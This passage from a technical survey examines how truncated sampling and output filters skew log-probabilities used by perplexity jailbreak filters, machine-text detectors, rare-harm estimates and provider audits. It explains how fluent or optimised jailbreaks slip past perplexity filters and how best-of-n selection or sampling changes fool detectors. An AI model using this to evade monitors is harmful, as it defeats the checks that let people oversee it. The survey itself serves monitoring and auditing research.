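Wang and colleagues also surveyed current practice by reading the code of 19 trainers and collecting 123 technical reports, papers and public recipes. They set aside 18 of the 123 that they had chosen because their software truncates by default. Of the remaining 105, 55 disclosed how they sampled during training. Seven of these (13%) left a mismatch uncorrected. Five truncated without a correction, and two used a temperature that the trainer ignored. Another 46 had no mismatch, and the last two truncated and corrected for it. The survey did not count importance ratios as a correction.

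The other 50 did not describe their training sampler. They include most of the reports on large models, so the 13% figure reflects public recipes rather than the practice of leading companies. Many model releases list settings such as top-p 0.95, but these are usually for evaluation and are weak evidence of how the models were trained.

Mismatches often come from default settings. ROLL, one of the surveyed programs, samples by default with a temperature of 0.95, top-p of 0.7 and top-k of 50, and its trainer adjusts for none of them. Several other programs added corrections during 2026. Before adding one to Hugging Face's TRL library, contributors compared three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 300 steps, entropy was 3.63 with truncation and no renormalisation in the trainer, 0.69 without top-p truncation, and 0.54 with both truncation and renormalisation. The run without renormalisation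 in the trainer already used importance ratios computed against the truncated distribution.

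## Perplexity monitors and detectors of machine-written text

Mismatched logprobs can also mislead people who monitor a model without training it. Perplexity is mainly used for safety in two ways: to flag prompts or outputs that are unusually hard for a model to predict, such as the strings of symbols that some attacks add to a request, and to tell machine text from human text, since models usually predict machine text more easily. Output filters don't affect the prompts that users write, so prompt monitors mostly fail for other reasons. Filters do change the perplexity of generated text, and they determine which outputs an operator can use to set an alarm threshold.

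### Perplexity filters for prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In 2023 researchers published GCG, a program that finds jailbreaks by repeatedly swapping tokens in a suffix added to the request. The suffixes look like gibberish, which suggested the simple defence of flagging prompts with unusually high perplexity.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG attack prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones and those containing code, mathematics or languages other than English. The attacks were long because of their suffixes, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length. In the test set it detected 355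 of 359 GCG attacks but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two filters, one that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt and one that measures it in windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value among a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Both filters stopped at least 99% of GCG attacks on five models. When the attack was also optimised for low perplexity, almost all of its prompts could pass the first filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The filters also flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to block and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

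Newer attacks produce fluent text, and simple perplexity filters now perform poorly. *SoK* (2025) tested nine attack methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that a perplexity filter stopped 38% of GCG prompts and none from the other eight methods. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports identical pass rates for six of these methods, so it adds little independent evidence. It attributes the filter's failures to thresholds calibrated on outside data, but a better threshold may not help. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) found that harmless prompts can have higher perplexity than hand-written jailbreaks, in which case any threshold that stops those jailbreaks also blocks the harmless prompts.

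Averaging over a prompt also dilutes the signal from a short attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, instead look for the point where the entropy of the model's next-token distribution shifts. Their detector measures this entropy at each position, subtracts the typical entropy over the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions), and divides by the usual spread. It adds the results to a running total that never falls below zero. In ordinary text, high and low values mostly cancel out. If the typical entropy is 1.0, the usual spread is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 10, a suffix whose tokens all have an entropy of 1.5 adds one unit per token and triggers the alarm after ten tokens.

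The test used 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexities. It measured AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the prompts were matched, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.51 across six models. The best windowed filter for each model reached 0.77 to 0.91, and the running total reached 0.82 to 0.91. On Llama-2-7B, a running total of negative logprobs did better than one of entropies (0.92 versus 0.88), so most of the gain came from adding up evidence along the prompt.

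Such a detector may be most useful as a low-compute first screen. On a stream of 17,297 mostly harmless prompts, it reduced calls to Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, by 17% to 22% without making detection less accurate.

### The Binoculars score

Plain perplexity is also a weak test of whether a machine wrote a text. An unusual prompt can lead a model to write unusual text, and a detector without the prompt may treat the text's high perplexity as a sign of a human author. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) explains that Binoculars, a detector published by Hans and colleagues in 2024, addresses this "Capybara Problem". Binoculars compares a text's perplexity with the perplexity expected from a model's predictions.

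It uses two related models with the same vocabulary, such as a base model and its chat version. If q and r are their next-token distributions, the score is

score = average of −ln q(actual token) / average of Σ r(y) × [−ln q(y)]

The numerator of the Binoculars score is the logarithm of the text's perplexity under the first model. The denominator is a cross-entropy, the average surprise under q if r chose each next token. Suppose a machine-written story on a strange subject has a log-perplexity of 4 nats per token and a cross-entropy of 5, while a human news report has 3 for both. The story's higher perplexity makes it look more human than the report. But its Binoculars score is 0.8 and the report's is 1.0, and the lower score correctly identifies the story as machine-written.

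*PADBen* (2025), a benchmark of text detectors, used Binoculars with one global threshold of 0.9015. Fast-DetectGPT, another common detector, uses the same two quantities as Binoculars but subtracts one from the other and divides the difference by a standard deviation. *SPADE* (November 2026) still used both detectors as baselines, with newer pairs of models.

Results vary widely between set-ups. In *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026), the average AUROC over five test sets ranged from 0.74 to 0.81 for plain likelihood and from 0.71 to 0.90 for Fast-DetectGPT. Commercial detectors often use another approach. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes GPTZero and Pangram as neural networks trained on human and machine text. They don't rely on a likelihood formula, but a change in sampling can still produce text unlike their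 training data.

### How truncation shifts the signal

Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 at every position, and top-2 sampling keeps the first two. Their probabilities sum to 0.85, so the sampler rescales them to 0.71 and 0.29. The last column of the table gives the Binoculars score if q and r are the same distribution.

| Text | Scored with | Perplexity | Score |
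|---|---|---|---|
| Untruncated samples | Raw logprobs | 2.81 | 1.00 |
| Top-2 samples | Raw logprobs | 2.16 | 0.74 |
| Top-2 samples | Sampler's logprobs | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.3, no truncation | Raw logprobs | 3.23 | 1.14 |

Truncation lowers the perplexity from 2.81 to 2.16 because the two least likely tokens never appear. Scoring the same text with the sampler's own probabilities multiplies the perplexity by the kept probability mass, which gives 1.83. A monitor that switches from raw to processed logprobs would therefore show a drop even if the text did not change.

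Truncation can help a text detector, as the score of 0.74 shows, because the raw model gives some probability to unlikely tokens that never appear in the truncated text. Using the sampler's distribution for both parts of the formula removes this signal, since the text is then exactly as surprising as expected under that distribution. A human text could also have infinite perplexity if it contained a single token outside the top two, because that token has probability zero under the sampler.

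People often choose such tokens. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) checked which tokens in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles common samplers could have produced. Averaged over five open models, top-k sampling with k = 10 kept 82% of the probability mass and excluded 19% of the tokens that people had written. Top-p with p = 0.9 kept 92% and excluded 9%. So people picked the excluded tokens about as often as the models' probabilities implied. In this respect, human text resembles the untruncated samples in the first row of the table.

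In a separate test on GPT-2 models with k = 10, the sampler excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% of those in function words. Someone who knows the model, the prompt and the sampling settings could use this directly, because a single excluded token shows that the text did not come from the sampler alone, though small numerical differences could still cause errors near the cut-off. Most detectors have none of this information and must rely on averages.

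### Decoding settings and detector accuracy

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) found that sampling methods designed to make text convincing to people left statistical traces that helped detectors. *DetectGPT* (2023) reported that both top-k and top-p sampling made detection easier on average.

*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) is the widest test of likelihood-based detectors across sampling settings. It used 2,000 human texts from 11 domains, with prompts for producing similar ones. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, wrote a counterpart to each text under 37 sampling settings. These were ordinary sampling and six values each for temperature, repetition penalty, top-k, top-p and two other truncation rules.

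Both detectors used Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version, which should favour them because these include the model that generated the text. The table shows some of the results. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one.

| Sampling | Average perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
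| Top-p 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Top-k 50 | 16.0 | 0.954 | 0.866 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |

Human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3, compared with 38.1 for machine text sampled without truncation, though a few extreme texts can dominate these averages. Stricter truncation made detection easier, and the Binoculars detector was almost perfect with top-p at 0.7.

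A temperature only slightly above 1 reversed the Binoculars ranking, so that nearly every machine text scored as more human than the human texts. At higher temperatures the text was nonsense that no reader would mistake for human writing. The repetition penalty is a more practical concern, because Binoculars was wrong most of the time at a penalty of 1.05, where the paper's example reads as clumsy but ordinary English.

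Dubois and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between the accuracy of the detector Binoculars and how far the sampler moves from the model. Severe truncation, for example, changes the distribution a lot but is easy to detect. Accuracy fell as the model's average entropy over the text rose (−0.91) and as the detector's two models disagreed more (−0.85). The size of a filter's effect on the distribution therefore doesn't predict its effect on a detector, which also depends on whether the filter makes text more or less predictable.

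Replacing the main scoring distribution with an average of all 37 sampling distributions raised the Binoculars AUROC from 0.636 to 0.680 for top-k 1,000, but only from 0.071 to 0.099 for the repetition penalty of 1.05. Training a classifier on text from a mixture of settings worked better. It was at least 95% accurate on each of those settings, whereas a classifier trained only on temperatures above 1 was 52% accurate on temperatures below 1. But the accuracy of a classifier trained on mixed settings fell to 72% when the human news articles came from a different source.

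Garcés Arias and colleagues studied more models, using about 1.9 million texts generated by six open models under 59 settings. Their classifiers used only two features, the text's average logprob under a fixed model and the variety of its word sequences. AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.924 as top-k rose from 1 to 15, and from 0.978 to 0.935 as top-p rose from 0.6 to 0.95. The software's default settings may have added further truncation, so these figures don't isolate the effects of top-k and top-p.

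A smaller experiment applied one truncation rule at a time, including samplers that keep every token above a minimum probability and so exclude fewer tokens that humans would choose. Compared with top-p at 0.9, the most permissive of these samplers lowered the detectors' AUROC by 0.14 to 0.16 for Qwen2-7B, but results for the older GPT2-XL were mixed. Truncation therefore explains part of what these detectors pick up, and how much depends on the model. Garcés Arias and colleagues conclude that such classifiers detect text generated under likelihood constraints rather than machine text in general.

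### Text that a filter has already selected

These experiments changed how the sampler chose tokens and did not reject finished outputs. A yes-or-no filter leaves the raw logprob of each accepted text unchanged but removes the rejected texts from the data. An operator who uses delivered text to set an alarm threshold is therefore basing it only on texts that passed the filter.

Suppose a filter rejects 2% of a model's answers, and the operator sets an alarm at the perplexity that 1% of delivered answers exceed. If the filter later fails, answers it would have rejected reach users. The alarm will catch most of them if they are garbled, but it may catch 1% or fewer if they are fluent and harmful. The delivered answers used for calibration could be identical in the two cases, so the operator cannot tell from them how well the alarm would work.

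With unlimited retries, a model can also change without affecting delivered text, as in the earlier KL examples where training changed only how often outputs passed the filter. If such a change raises the share of rejected answers from 1% to 20%, no statistic computed from delivered text can detect it, but it can be detected from retry counts because the average number of draws per request rises from 1.01 to 1.25.

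Even when changed text reaches users, an average can hide it, much as the loss per token hid the filtering in the work of Welbl and colleagues. Suppose answers average 1 nat per token, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between answers, and one answer in 10,000 becomes garbled and averages 3 nats. The overall average rises by only 0.0002 nats, and an operator would need about 4 million answers, including 400 garbled ones, for the rise to reach two standard errors. An alarm set at 2 nats for individual answers would catch a typical garbled answer the first time one appeared.

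The same dilution happens within an answer. Ten garbled tokens that average 6 nats raise the average of a 500-token answer from 1 to 1.1 nats, which is well within normal variation. A ten-token window or a running total would make them obvious. Neither method helps if the important change is in the meaning of fluent text, because its perplexity may not change.

Best-of-n can also select for a detector's mistakes. If a detector misses 5% of a model's texts, someone who generates 32 independent texts and delivers the one with the most human-like score will evade it 81% of the time. The detector still misses only 5% of ordinary samples, so a benchmark built from those samples would greatly overstate how well it works on the delivered text.

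### When a stable baseline is enough

A monitor can work with incorrect likelihoods if the sampler, the filter and the kind of traffic stay the same, and if the changes that matter affect the text being scored. It only has to detect when a score leaves its usual range, and a constant error doesn't prevent that.

Some monitors meet these conditions. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) trains a language model on normal computer logs and flags new entries with high perplexity as possible attacks. The model doesn't write the entries, so no sampler or output filter affects them. Prompt filters are also unaffected, unless they also score the model's earlier answers in a conversation.

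Changing the sampling settings can shift the perplexity baseline for generated text even if the model stays the same. In the four-token example, turning off truncation raises the perplexity from 2.16 to 2.81. The baseline can also miss a change in the model. If the probabilities of the last two tokens shift from 0.1 and 0.05 to 0.01 and 0.14, top-2 samples still have a perplexity of 2.16, because neither token can appear. If truncation is later turned off, the fourth token will be almost three times as common as it would have been before the model changed.

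Recalibrating a monitor on fresh delivered text is enough if the operator knows that the settings or traffic have changed and the monitor can still separate normal text from what it is meant to catch. Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect their detector to need recalibration if harmless prompts change substantially. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it shows whether recalibration could work. With a repetition penalty of 1.05, Fast-DetectGPT's scores for human and machine text overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them. Binoculars instead gave most machine text scores above the human range, which a second threshold for unusually high scores could catch.

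To detect changes in the model itself, the operator should score outputs before filtering them. For a filter that rejects whole outputs, this means computing raw logprobs for every draw, including the rejected ones. For truncated sampling, the operator can record the entropy of the full next-token distribution at each position, which doesn't depend on which token the sampler draws. In the example above, the exponential of this entropy falls from 2.81 to 2.65 when the last two probabilities change, although the truncated samples look the same. Truncation still affects the earlier text that each distribution depends on, so a comparison of two model versions should use the same texts for both.

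An operator who worries that the filter might fail, or that the model is producing more of what the filter blocks, needs a record of rejections. Counts are enough to reveal a change in the rejection rate, but to estimate the share of rejected answers that an alarm would catch, the operator also needs their text or scores. A random sample of 500 rejected answers would give that share to within about four percentage points (a 95% interval). If a classifier blocks requests before the model answers, there is nothing to score, so the operator would have to generate answers to some of those requests without delivering them.

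## Log-probability probes and audits of deployed models

Evaluators use likelihoods to measure a deployed system at a single point in time. Some estimate how often a model writes a rare harmful output, but they must account for filtering before the estimate applies to what users receive. Others read an answer from the probability of a token such as "yes". That probability describes the model at only one position and may disagree with the text the model goes on to write. Auditors who check which model a provider serves usually test the delivered system, so they may mistake the effect of a filter or fallback for a different model.

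### Estimating a rare harmful output

Plain sampling is a slow way to measure rare events. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), measuring an event with a probability of one in 100,000 may take about a million samples, so small tests miss such events. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

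They reduce the number of samples with importance sampling, which draws from a less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference:

1. Build the unsafe version. The difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless examples gives a "steering vector". Adding this vector during generation makes harmful answers more common.
2. Keep the unsafe version close to the original, by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. A search on a tenth of the requests picks the settings.
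3. Sample answers from this version and have a judge model mark each one as harmful or harmless.
4. Give each harmful answer x the weight π(x)/q(x), where q is the unsafe version's distribution, and each harmless answer a weight of zero. The average weight is the estimate.

Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 samples, and the unsafe version does so half the time, with the same relative probabilities among harmful answers. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

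Mixing in some of the original model's probabilities ensures that the unsafe version can write every harmful answer that the original can, as importance sampling requires. But if the unsafe version rarely writes a certain kind of harmful answer, a modest sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. In tests, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs the model's weights, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over to the estimate. If the deployed sampler truncates, the logprobs for π must include the truncation, or the estimate will apply to the untruncated model.

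Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to prompts instead. Their small models always pick the most probable token, so the only randomness is in the prompt, a string of random tokens. They used about 65,000 runs of the model to estimate how often it outputs a chosen token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Searching for prompts that produce the token and reweighting them gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's usual logits. But for the rarest tokens, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that the search often finds no such prompt, so the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a filter could easily block a single harmful token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs.

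### From the model's rate to the delivered rate

Let h be the probability that a sample is harmful, m the share of harmful samples that the filter misses, and f the share of harmless samples that it wrongly rejects. The acceptance probability is

Z = hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)

If the system makes one attempt and refuses when the filter rejects it, the user receives a harmful answer with probability hm. If it retries until an answer passes, the probability is hm/Z.

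Suppose a jailbreak makes 95% of a model's samples harmful, and the filter blocks 99% of those and passes every harmless one. Then the share of samples that are harmful and pass the filter is hm = 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and the share of all samples that pass is Z = 0.0095 + 0.05 = 0.0595.

| System | Harmful | Harmless | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| One attempt, then refusal | 0.95% | 5% | 94.05% |
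| Up to four attempts, then refusal | 3.5% | 18.3% | 78.2% |
| Retry until one passes | 16% | 84% | 0% |
| Up to four attempts, then the least bad | 81.7% | 18.3% | 0% |

With the same model and filter, retrying until the filter accepts an answer delivers a harmful answer 17 times as often as refusing after one failed attempt, because each retry gives the model another chance to write a harmful answer that the filter misses. Retrying with the filter divides the odds of harm by 100, from 19 to 0.19, whereas refusing after one failed attempt divides the probability of harm by 100. The last row describes a filter like the one Welbl and colleagues tested.

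Retries matter much less when harm is rare. If h is one in 10,000, a harmful answer gets through about once in a million requests, whether the system tries once or retries without limit. Retries matter more if the filter also rejects many harmless answers. If it rejects 90% of them on a sensitive subject, retrying raises the rate to one in 100,000.

The conversion requires the filter's miss rate for the specific prompt, which can differ greatly from its average miss rate. An operator can avoid estimating this rate by changing step 3 of the method above to count only answers that are harmful and also pass the filter. The average weight then estimates hm directly. For a system that retries, the operator divides this by an estimate of Z from ordinary samples. The judge has to be more reliable than the filter. If the same classifier served as both, no answer could both pass and count as harmful,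 so the estimate would always be zero.

Users can also resend a request themselves. In the example, a user who sends the request 100 times to the system that refuses after one attempt has a 61.5% chance of receiving at least one harmful answer.

### Forecasts for many requests

A deployed model may receive billions of requests, far more than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of requests to predict the risk of rare behaviours across many more. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the request produces a given behaviour, and study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests.

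Under their model, the negative logarithm of that highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The negative logarithm has fallen from 6 to 5, so the forecast is 4.2 for 10,000 requests and 3.5 for 100,000, which is a probability of about one in 3,000. The method fits a line to the ten highest values. In the tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

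Most of these tests used the logprob of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for the elicitation probability, because it takes a single pass to compute. This gives a lower bound, since the model could give the same information in other words. An output filter can make the bound useless, because blocking that exact sentence reduces its delivered probability to zero even though a reworded version may still get through. Jones and colleagues also ran smaller tests that sampled 100 or more answers per request and searched them for a keyword, which covers different wordings.

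A filter can also change which request is riskiest, because it may reliably block the harmful outputs of the prompt most likely to produce them. A forecast for the deployed system should therefore convert each request's probability to its value after filtering before extrapolating. Harmless-looking changes in wording can matter too, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 0.0002 to 0.45.

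### Reading an answer from one token

Evaluators often ask a model a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities of "A" and "B", or "yes" and "no", as the first token of its answer. This takes one forward pass and gives a probability instead of a single choice. Jones and colleagues used this method to test for power-seeking, but cautioned that such answers might not reflect how the model behaves on open-ended prompts.

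The probabilities can also disagree with the model's written answer to the same question. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers of models trained to follow instructions, especially on sensitive questions that they might refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that first-token probabilities and written answers matched in only one of the models it tested, Mistral. In the other models, the written answers were more robust to changes in the question.

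For example, suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.1, "No" with 0.2 and "I" with 0.7. Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives 33% for "Yes". But if half of the answers that begin with "I" go on to agree and the other half refuse, the model's written answers are 45% yes, 20% no and 35% refusal. Excluding refusals, 69% of the answers are yes.

A filter on finished answers changes the delivered first token according to what tends to follow it:

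delivered probability of first token t = π(t) × Zₜ / Z

Here Zₜ is the chance that an answer beginning with t passes. If the system in the example rejects refusals and retries, half of the answers that begin with "I" pass and Z is 0.65. Users then see "I" first 54% of the time, "No" 31% and "Yes" 15%. The model's own first-token probabilities stay the same. The rescaled figure of 33% is exactly right for a different system whose token mask allows only "Yes" and "No".

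Newer work is more careful about where and how to read the probability. *The First Token Knows* (2026) skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. Because Qwen3-8B has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) takes the larger of the two probabilities. The text before the answer can also change the probability. When *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) repeated one request to rate a research paper, the probability of three stars was 90% in one run and 82% in another, where the model had formatted its answer differently. Probabilities sometimes varied even when the answers were identical.

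A high first-token probability may also reflect a habit of phrasing. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely less than one in a million. When the researchers forced it to start with each of these tokens, its accuracy on school mathematics stayed nearly the same.

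Commercial services that return logprobs typically give only the top 20 tokens or fewer. *MORABLES* (2025) found that GPT-4o's top 20 consistently included the answer labels, but other models and questions can leave some out. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability evenly among the missing options, capping each share at the probability of the least likely option listed. This can overstate the missing options' probabilities. Suppose the top 20 tokens add up to 0.98, two options are missing, and the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0005. An even split gives each missing option 0.01, but neither can exceed 0.0005, because it would then have been in the top 20.

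### Comparing samples to check a model's identity

Customers who pay for a named model can't see whether the provider has compressed it, changed it or replaced it with a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the provider's answers with answers from a trusted copy. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where their tokens match. It adds the average count within each set and subtracts twice the average count between the sets. If two reference answers match at 8 positions on average, two provider answers at 12, and one of each at 9, the result is 8 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 2. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same distribution. Repeating the calculation on reference samples alone, or on answers shuffled between the two sets, shows how large a value chance could produce.

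With a 5% false-alarm rate and ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected typical changes, such as compression and watermarking, about three times in four (median power 77.4%). In the summer of 2024, at a 1% false-alarm rate, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models. A flag does not prove that the weights differ, because the test assumes that both sides use the same decoding settings. For example, answers from Perplexity, an AI search company, were less varied than the reference answers, which stricter truncation could also cause. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers at a 5% false-alarm rate and flagged one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. According to the paper, passing does not certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

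Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address a harder case, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Their audit needs one answer per prompt and a local copy of the claimed model. It works as follows:

1. For each answer, add up the negative logprobs of its tokens, subtract the total that the model's distributions predict, and divide by the expected spread. If the predicted total is 100 nats and the spread is 10, an answer with 135 nats scores 3.5.
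2. Find one temperature for the whole batch that brings the average score to zero. This absorbs most of the effect of the provider's unknown settings, which shift all the answers together.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3. Flag the provider if the count exceeds a threshold calibrated on the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible settings.

On 26 honest services for two open models, the audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by another model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. It almost never detected the previous release of Qwen when the developer's own platform served that release with default settings.

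Calibrating the audit on the right settings was essential. When the plausible settings left out repetition and presence penalties, the audit flagged the Qwen developer's own service 26.9% of the time. A service that openly added a system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Using only the top 20 logprobs at each position cut detection of the main Qwen substitute in long answers from 69% to 8%, because the tokens that revealed the substitution were usually outside the top 20.

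A filter's effect on this audit depends on what the system does after blocking an answer. If it retries the same model, the delivered answers are still ordinary samples from that model, so unusual answers become more common by a factor of at most 1/Z. If it falls back to a second model for safety, the audit can't distinguish this from hidden substitution. An auditor should exclude answers that the provider labels as fallbacks, or use prompts that the provider's classifiers are unlikely to block.

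### Tracking logprobs and replaying random seeds

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, look for changes over time with a much cheaper test. They send the single letter "x" ten times, request one output token and average the returned logprob of each candidate token. They repeat this later and take the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They then randomly reshuffle the 20 responses to test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If a token is missing from one response, they use the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.

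On 290 altered versions of five small models, this test had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. The team also monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms per service each year, so the team counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations. The actual false-alarm rate is unknown because the providers they contacted either did not reply or would not give details.

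Because the test uses the first token's logprobs, it can't detect a new filter on finished answers. It can also wrongly indicate a new model when the logprobs switch from raw to processed (a setting in vLLM).

This method only works if the provider returns logprobs, and most don't. Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 services they could reach through OpenRouter, or 23%, returned them in 2025. Azure and Fireworks returned 5 per token, xAI returned 8 and the others returned 20. The 164 services included all of xAI's available models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. Most GPT-5-series models reportedly don't return logprobs. The safest way to check a service is to send it a one-token request.

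An auditor can replay an answer if the provider cooperates, but requiring identical tokens would not work, because computers round numbers differently depending on which requests they process together. *MarginGate* (2026) found that this alone changed between 0.3% and 0.6% of tokens. At a rate of 0.5%, 78% of 300-token answers would have at least one changed token.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for such differences. Many samplers add random noise to each logit, scaled by the temperature, and pick the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the random seed can regenerate the noise. Suppose the logits of "blue" and "clear" are 2.0 and 1.0, and their noise values are 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the auditor expects "blue". If the provider returned "clear", the token's score is the gap of 0.2, which rounding might explain. A gap of 5 would be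 much more suspicious. Tokens that truncation should have removed get a fixed maximum score.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens when the auditor's hardware and software closely matched the provider's. With more varied hardware, it failed to detect small errors, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, in one of three models. Without a shared seed, auditors can use the average negative logprob of the tokens, but detecting changes such as compression then takes 5 to 10 times as many samples. A dishonest provider can also defeat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right.

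Retries complicate the replay. Reusing the same seed would mostly repeat the rejected answer, so the system has to change the seed, and the auditor needs the seed that produced the accepted answer. Even then, a successful replay shows only that the model generated that answer. To check that the provider applied the filter or best-of-n honestly, the auditor needs the seeds of all the attempts and access to the filter or scorer.

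| Audit | Sampling details needed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Same settings for both sets of samples | Chosen in advance (1% in the 2024 audit) |
| *API-TAIL* | A range of plausible settings | At most 6.9% on 26 honest services |
| Logprob tracking | Raw or processed logprobs | Unknown in the field |
| *DiFR* with a shared seed | Temperature, top-p, top-k and seed | Chosen in advance (1% in tests) |

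### Delivered text that outsiders cannot score

Several of these methods compute a likelihood from the returned text. But the model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, and many sequences may produce the same text, so the probability of the text is the sum of their probabilities.

Retokenisation is the mildest case. A service usually returns characters, so the auditor has to split them into tokens again. The model might have written "sunlight" as one token or as "sun" followed by "light". If the two splits have probabilities of 0.010 and 0.0005, the word has a probability of 0.0105, but the standard split gives only 0.010. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, like computing Z for a fixed output length.

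The standard split alone usually gives nearly the same log-probability as summing over all splits. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the sum by importance sampling and found that ignoring the other splits changed the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words. This error is negligible for perplexity but may matter for importance ratios. If a 500-token text has a logprob of −1,000, an error of 0.5% is 5 nats, or a factor of 148 in probability. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that the standard split is a poor guide for models trained on randomly varied splits. A token mask can cause a similar problem. If it bans the single token for a word, the sampler may still spell the word from smaller pieces, and scoring the standard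 split would then give the delivered text a probability of zero.

Edits can make the error much larger. Suppose a system replaces phone numbers with "[removed]", and the model writes some phone number at a given point 2% of the time. Every number produces the same delivered text, so that text has a probability of 0.02 there, but the model might assign the literal word "[removed]" a probability of one in a billion. If a second model rewrites the answer, the probability of the delivered text is the sum, over every possible draft, of the draft's probability times the chance that the second model turns it into that text. Averaging that chance over sampled drafts gives an unbiased estimate, but the chance is close to zero for nearly every draft.

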